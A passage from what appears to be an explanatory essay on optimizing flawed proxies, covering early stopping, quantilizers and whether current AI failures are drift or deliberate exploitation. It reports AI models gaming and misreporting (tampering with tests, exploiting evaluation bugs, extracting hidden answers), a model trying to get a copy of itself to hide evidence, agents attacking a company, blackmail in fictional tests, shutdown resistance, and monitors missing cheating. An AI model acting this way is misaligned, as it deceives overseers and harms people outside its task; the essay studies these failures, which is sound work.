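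U is still rising, but more slowly. Each new wall turns the walker further from the compass's direction, so V becomes more likely to fall as optimization continues.

If the compass is wrong by at most an angle θ, walking along a wall can reduce V only if θ and the walker's turn away from the compass's direction add up to more than 90°. She should therefore stop when her progress per metre in the compass's direction falls below sin θ. For an error of 60° the limit is 0.87, so she would stop at the wall.

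The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world. The loss was smaller when θ was small. The rule loses reward because it stops as soon as continuing would make things worse along any direction within θ of the compass, even if that direction isn't the right one. If the right direction had been 60° to the other side of the compass, following the same wall would have led almost straight toward the goal, and stopping would have been a mistake.

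The rule also requires knowing θ. If the proxy is further from V than assumed, the rule may give no protection. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from a sample of expensive expert judgements. Estimating it is easier in a grid with a few dozen squares than in a world where a system can create situations that no expert has seen.

### Choosing at random from the best few

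Jessica Taylor proposed another kind of limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a trusted base distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random, in proportion to the base probabilities.

Sampling at random from the top fraction q of actions makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so it multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q. For example, suppose that one of a million equally likely actions is catastrophic and q is 0.01. The quantilizer then picks at random from the 10,000 actions that U ranks highest. Even if U wrongly ranks the catastrophic action first, the chance of picking it is one in 10,000, which is 100 times the original risk.

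In the example of the power plant with nine dials, a random setting produces 40.5 on average, and the best safe setting produces 80. The climbing program goes past 80 and blows up the plant. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 produces about 63, roughly 17 less than the best safe setting, and has a one in ten million chance of blowing up the plant.

Limiting the KL divergence is a weaker safeguard than using a quantilizer, because it limits only an average. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed scores, a chatbot could make some extreme answers ten million times as likely while its KL divergence stayed below 0.0002. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely.

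The guarantee holds only if the base distribution is as safe as people think, and confirming a risk of one in a million takes millions of trials. The distribution must also contain useful actions, because a quantilizer can't find a cure that nobody would ever have tried. And actions that are safe when people take them occasionally may be dangerous when thousands of copies of a system take them at once.

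The guarantee also covers only one choice. Over 10,000 independent choices, a one-in-10,000 risk per choice becomes a total risk of about 63%, compared with about 1% without the quantilizer.

Splitting a plan into steps can weaken the guarantee further. Suppose a disaster requires two particular steps, each with a base probability of one in 1,000, so the chance of both is one in a million. A quantilizer that ranks whole plans can raise this to at most one in 10,000. If it ranks each step separately, each step could become as likely as one in ten, and the disaster as likely as one in 100.

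### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues show that weakly optimizing a flawed proxy can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts with a random mixture of the best uninformed policies and incurs a penalty for moving away from it. However little information a designer can provide about V, some proxy within that limit, combined with some level of optimization pressure, makes the agent do better on average than the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies sometimes turn out better than others.

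For instance, a power company might have two maintenance plans that look equally good. One is worth 0.6 and the other 0.4, so choosing at random is worth 0.5 on average. A hint that identifies the better plan 51% of the time carries only about 0.0003 bits of information, but always following it raises the average to 0.502.

The gain can therefore be tiny. The theorem supports the idea that limiting optimization can work, but it doesn't specify which proxy to use or how much to optimize it. It also doesn't guarantee that a safe and useful level of optimization exists for a proxy the designer already has.

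### Whether people would see the decline

Neth suggests deciding when to stop by watching the results. In what he calls "chill optimization", people build the best proxy they can, optimize it until things start getting worse, then stop and look for a better proxy. They don't have to measure V exactly, only tell whether it is going up or down.

Neth acknowledges that even this can be hard. V may depend on things nobody can measure, and the effects of optimization may be delayed. Other events can also hide those effects, as when a natural disaster makes a good policy look harmful or a growing economy makes a harmful one look good.

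A delay can be very costly. Suppose that after m months of optimization the gain in V is m × (20 − m), which has the same shape as the best-of-n curve. It peaks at 100 in month 10. People notice a problem once the gain has fallen to 96, in month 12, but their information may be out of date:

| Delay before people see the results | Month in which they stop | Gain in V when they stop |
|---|---|---|
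| None | 12 | 96 |
| 5 months | 17 | 51 |
| 12 months | 24 | −96 |

With a year's delay, they stop when things are almost as far below the starting point as the peak was above it. If the harm is also hard to reverse, stopping doesn't bring back what they lost.

Several researchers have looked for earlier warning signs. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which studies AI models for legal reasoning, tracks the correlation between U and V over a system's recent answers. A correlation near 1 is healthy, and a drift toward 0 or below is a warning. Calculating the correlation requires measuring V for at least some answers, which can be expensive.

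A drop in the correlation can also be a false alarm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that when errors are normally distributed, the correlation weakens among the highest-scoring options even though V keeps growing.

To detect a decline, developers need both a fixed set of old cases and independent judgements of new outputs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if developers set a new baseline from each new version's own outputs, the baseline moves with the system and may hide the decline. A fixed set avoids this, but U may still work well on the old cases after it has stopped working on the system's new outputs.

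All these methods assume that V declines gradually. Demski and Garrabrant write in *Embedded Agency* that an extremal failure may come with little or no warning. In the power plant, each turn of a dial adds exactly 1 to both U and V until the last one, which causes the explosion and lowers V by more than 1,000. Anyone who waits for V to fall before stopping therefore stops one turn too late.

Gao and colleagues provide the best evidence that decline can be predictable. They chose their best-of-n curve using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and the curve correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. But they also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues that found abrupt changes in some settings. A smooth curve for chatbot answers is weak evidence about a system that can take untested actions, because a new kind of action could change V suddenly.

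### Whether people would stop

Even people who know the safe limit may have reasons to exceed it. Neth mentions that laws or institutions may require people to keep optimizing a failing proxy. He also expects developers to apply more optimization pressure if they keep increasing the computing power they use for training.

Neither he nor Marklund and colleagues model competition, but it could matter because stopping early can give up gains. In the experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, most proxies never produced the rise and fall that their early-stopping rule guards against. A company that ignored such a rule would often do better than one that followed it, and might conclude that the rule was unnecessary.

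A company using a quantilizer would be similarly tempted to choose from a smaller top fraction. If scores follow a normal distribution, choosing from the top 1% gives an average score 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, while choosing from the top 0.01% gives 4.0. If the base risk is one in a million, the upper bound on the risk rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100. The company gets the higher score every time, while the extra risk may go unnoticed for years and may fall mostly on other people.

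Companies can also exceed the limit by mistake. Suppose the safe level is 100, and ten companies make estimates of it that are right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 10. If each company optimizes up to its own estimate, the one that goes furthest will reach about 115 on average. This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to estimates of safety. The result may be tolerable if only that company's customers suffer, but not if one system can do irreversible damage to everyone.

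Finally, a system with a wrong long-term goal may resist being switched off. Neth thinks it is unclear how much of the apparent resistance in current language models is role-play. He also thinks it is arguably easier to build a system that accepts being switched off than to write the best possible proxy for every situation.

Stopping training early doesn't require the system's cooperation, because developers do it before anyone uses the system, but it limits only the optimization that happens in training. Suppose a company stops training a chatbot when V peaks, and users then have it write 1,000 answers and keep the one that the same reward model scores highest. They are optimizing the same proxy further, which may lower V. An agent that plans by searching through thousands of possible actions does something similar each time it runs. A safe limit has to cover both how long developers train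 the system and how hard the finished system searches.

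## Whether failures of current AI systems are drift or exploitation

Suppose a teacher gives higher marks to longer essays. One pupil's essays gradually get longer because long ones keep earning better marks, though he never works out why they do. Another pupil realizes that the teacher only counts pages, so she widens her margins. Neither writes better essays, but only the second pupil understands the flaw in the marking.

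Current AI systems fail through both drift and exploitation. In *drift*, a system improves its score with no sign that it represents the gap between the score and what people want. In *exploitation*, it identifies the scorer or the rule and acts on a flaw in it. If drift alone can do severe damage, a catastrophe doesn't require a motive to exploit anything, but if severe damage comes only from exploitation, sincere optimization is less dangerous than the four-premise argument implies.

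Researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a failure was drift or exploitation, so they also read the reasoning a model writes before it acts and measure its internal activity. Some failures may look like drift only because nobody made these checks.

### Flattery and legal jargon

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

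OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's checks didn't stop the release. The new version did well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and sided with the users. The user trial had much the same weakness as the new reward signal, since both measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery.

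The release began on Thursday, 24 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

GPT-4o's sycophancy looks like drift. Training made agreeable answers more common because they scored well, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model represented the thumbs-up signal internally and optimized for it. But OpenAI doesn't report looking for such a representation, so this is only weak evidence that none existed.

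The experiment in *Better Call Reward* is more controlled. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. They rewarded it for citations, legal jargon and length, but not for correct answers. On 320 test questions, its correct answers fell from 160, the number expected from guessing, to 23.

After training, the model mostly stopped giving answers. It ended only 11% of its responses with a yes or no in the required form, down from 90% before training. It got about two thirds of those answers right, but there were only about 35, too few to show that it had kept its legal ability.

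The paper calls this "strategic abstention" and argues that a model loses no reward by refusing to commit itself. It also acknowledges a simpler explanation, that the model may have run out of room before it reached its answer. The model had to put its answer last, and the system cut off every response at 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. Testing with a higher limit would help distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the training rewarded the wrong thing, and there is no evidence that the model was trying to fool the scorer. The study covers one model and one training run.

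The researchers had also designed a warning score for answers that only looked lawyerly. The score depended almost entirely on length, so it rose to its maximum along with the reward and stopped distinguishing good answers from bad ones. Like OpenAI's user trial, it had the same error it was supposed to catch.

### Cheating on tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often AI models cheat on programming tasks, such as by tampering with a test instead of correcting the code. It changes the tests in existing tasks to contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by violating the instructions. For example, the instructions might imply that a function should return 2 while the test requires 3.

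Each task had two versions. One changed a single expected result, and the other added a test that contradicted an existing one. When the tasks involved repairing real software with many files, GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated on 76% of the first version and 54% of the second. On short, self-contained problems with one changed result, it cheated on only 2.9%.

In one of the more elaborate cases, the tests required an error code to equal two different pieces of text, and GPT-5 passed them by writing an object that counted as equal to any text. The instructions had told the models not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. Finding a way to satisfy contradictory tests under those instructions is hard to describe as drift.

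But small changes to the instructions made a large difference. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate ranged from 92% under looser instructions to 1% under the strictest. The loosest version asked the model both to follow the specification and to pass every test. The model couldn't do both, so some of this "cheating" may have been a guess about which request mattered more.

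In the main experiments, a model that failed the tests received feedback and had to continue. When the researchers let models end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory software tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and the rate for o3, an earlier OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. At least for the two OpenAI models, much of the cheating seems to have depended on having no easy way to stop.

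These percentages don't show how often models cheat on ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found cheating on tasks that it hadn't designed to be impossible. It was measuring the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, and METR's estimate depended on how it counted those attempts:

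| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR cautions that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

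OpenAI also told METR about incidents outside these tests, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Concealment is stronger evidence of exploitation than a high score, because it is directed at the people checking. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a test attacked the company Hugging Face. METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding how the scorer worked, rather than by stealing the answers.

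Such behaviour might still come from an ordinary goal. A reader of a Planned Obsolescence blog essay about the incident suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator had become useful for that.

### When the same trick changes category

Whether a failure is drift or exploitation can also change during training. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained coding models to pass an incomplete set of tests and used a fuller set, held out from training, to measure whether the code worked.

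They give an example in which a model has to sort a list. At step 20 of training, it sorts the list properly. At step 40, it submits an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with, and in its reasoning it treats this as a correct solution. At step 80, it submits the same trick but expresses doubt. At step 140, it states that the trick doesn't solve the problem but will pass the tests anyway. By then the trick, which first looked like a mistake, has become exploitation.

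Beigi and colleagues also asked the models whether fixed examples of code were correct, whether the tests would accept them, and which weakness in the tests would explain the difference. During training, the models became better at answering all three questions, in that order, before they cheated often. High scores predicted later cheating even when a model still rarely cheated. When the researchers suppressed the corresponding patterns in a model's internal activity, it cheated less and kept most of its coding ability.

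This is evidence that representing the gap helps to cause some of the cheating, but a model can represent the gap without wanting to exploit it. A programmer who knows what a test misses can use that to write better code, and Beigi and colleagues say their models can too. AI judges also gave most of the scores, though people checked a sample.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, found the reverse combination, in which the behaviour looks like exploitation but the internal evidence is less clear. They gave two small language models permission to edit the tests that determined their reward, without prompting them to use it. Both models began by rewriting the tests, but left in checks that their own code failed. The models went back to solving the problems honestly and had little success on the harder ones. After about 25 training steps, they returned to rewriting the tests, this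 time replacing the checks with statements that always passed.

Wu and Tang looked for internal patterns associated with taking shortcuts, deceiving people and being evaluated. The shortcut pattern followed the cheating closely, while the other two followed it less closely and less consistently. Wu and Tang conclude that the models represented cheating mainly as an opportunistic shortcut. However, the patterns came from contrasting pairs of sentences about other subjects, so they may not capture how these models represent deception in code.

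Honest success also affected whether and when the models returned to cheating. On easier problems, one of the two models kept succeeding honestly and never returned to cheating. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions could contribute to training, both models returned to cheating sooner. *Breaking Bad* (2026) reports a related effect, in which repeated failure strengthens an internal pattern associated with things going badly, which increases cheating. If so, some cheating is a response to failure rather than drift or a standing interest in finding flaws.

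### Whether flawed training creates a habit of exploitation

Neither side in the dispute about diamonds tested whether occasional rewards for using loopholes would teach a system to look for more of them, but later experiments provide relevant evidence.

Cheating can carry over from one task to another. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that models that learned to cheat at a task called Countdown also cheated more often at chess. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained to game coding tests became more sycophantic, although its training had also rewarded it for evading a detector.

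The effect may extend to more serious behaviour. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. After it learned to cheat, they put it in fictional situations where it could, for example, blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague to expand its own role. It behaved worse than models that never learned to cheat during training.

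Then they repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but it did about as well in the fictional situations as models that had never learned to cheat. So the wider damage seems to depend on how the model interprets the cheating. Training may reinforce a willingness to break rules if the cheating breaks one, but may teach only a narrow skill if the cheating is allowed.

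This remedy may not be reliable. Jose and Stastny mention that Golechha and colleagues, who ran a similar experiment on other models, found no measurable benefit from it. Jose and Stastny also tried to establish the idea in advance by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating and defended it when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than the model not trained on the documents.

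Their experiment shows how exploitation spreads but not how it starts, because the model's instructions contained hints about the flaws. The sorting example from Beigi and colleagues is better evidence of a change from drift to exploitation, although its tests were exploitable throughout training. Training might favour honest habits more if loopholes appeared only occasionally and people soon closed them.

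### How far these cases are from catastrophe

None of these failures was a catastrophe. GPT-4o's flattery may have harmed some users in ways that restoring the old version couldn't undo, but OpenAI noticed the problem within days and reversed it in less than a week. The legal model was an experiment, and it declined from guessing to mostly not answering. The cheating in *ImpossibleBench* and in METR's time-horizon tests deprived the researchers of good measurements.

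The attack on Hugging Face is more worrying because it affected a real company. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a "major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get.

People also don't notice every failure. When Zhong and colleagues used other AI models to check the records of their experiments for cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of it on short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger software tasks. In one case the monitoring models missed, a model had explained its violation as "backward compatibility", meaning support for older software. The researchers couldn't tell whether this was a deliberate excuse or a misunderstanding.

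### What would favour each view

A failure would support the claim that sincere optimization is enough to cause catastrophe if it did severe, irreversible damage and researchers had looked for a representation of the gap and found none. No known case comes close. A more practical test would be to suppress a representation of the gap, as Beigi and colleagues did, and measure how much harm remains. If large losses continued, exploitation wouldn't be necessary for them. Beigi and colleagues found that cheating dropped, which suggests that some of the loss depends on exploitation, at least in coding tests.

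People who think small errors in values do little harm would expect drift to stay mild and reversible as developers build more capable systems and optimize them harder. The GPT-4o episode fits this expectation, but it is only one case. OpenAI was also watching the product closely and could replace it in a day, so the episode provides little evidence about systems whose effects are slow to appear or hard to undo.

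On Carlsmith's view, a well-trained refusal to break rules can hold even when breaking them would help the system reach a goal. GPT-5's fall from 54% to 9% when it could ask for help is mildly encouraging, but Claude Opus 4.1 changed less, and GPT-5.6 Sol attempted concealment. Better evidence would be systems leaving a task unfinished rather than breaking a rule, including when they have good reason to think nobody would find out.

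A fall in detected cheating alone would be harder to interpret. METR finds it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If later models showed far less misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, since those models could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ruling this out would require deep access to a company's internal systems, which outside evaluators don't get in ordinary pre-release tests.
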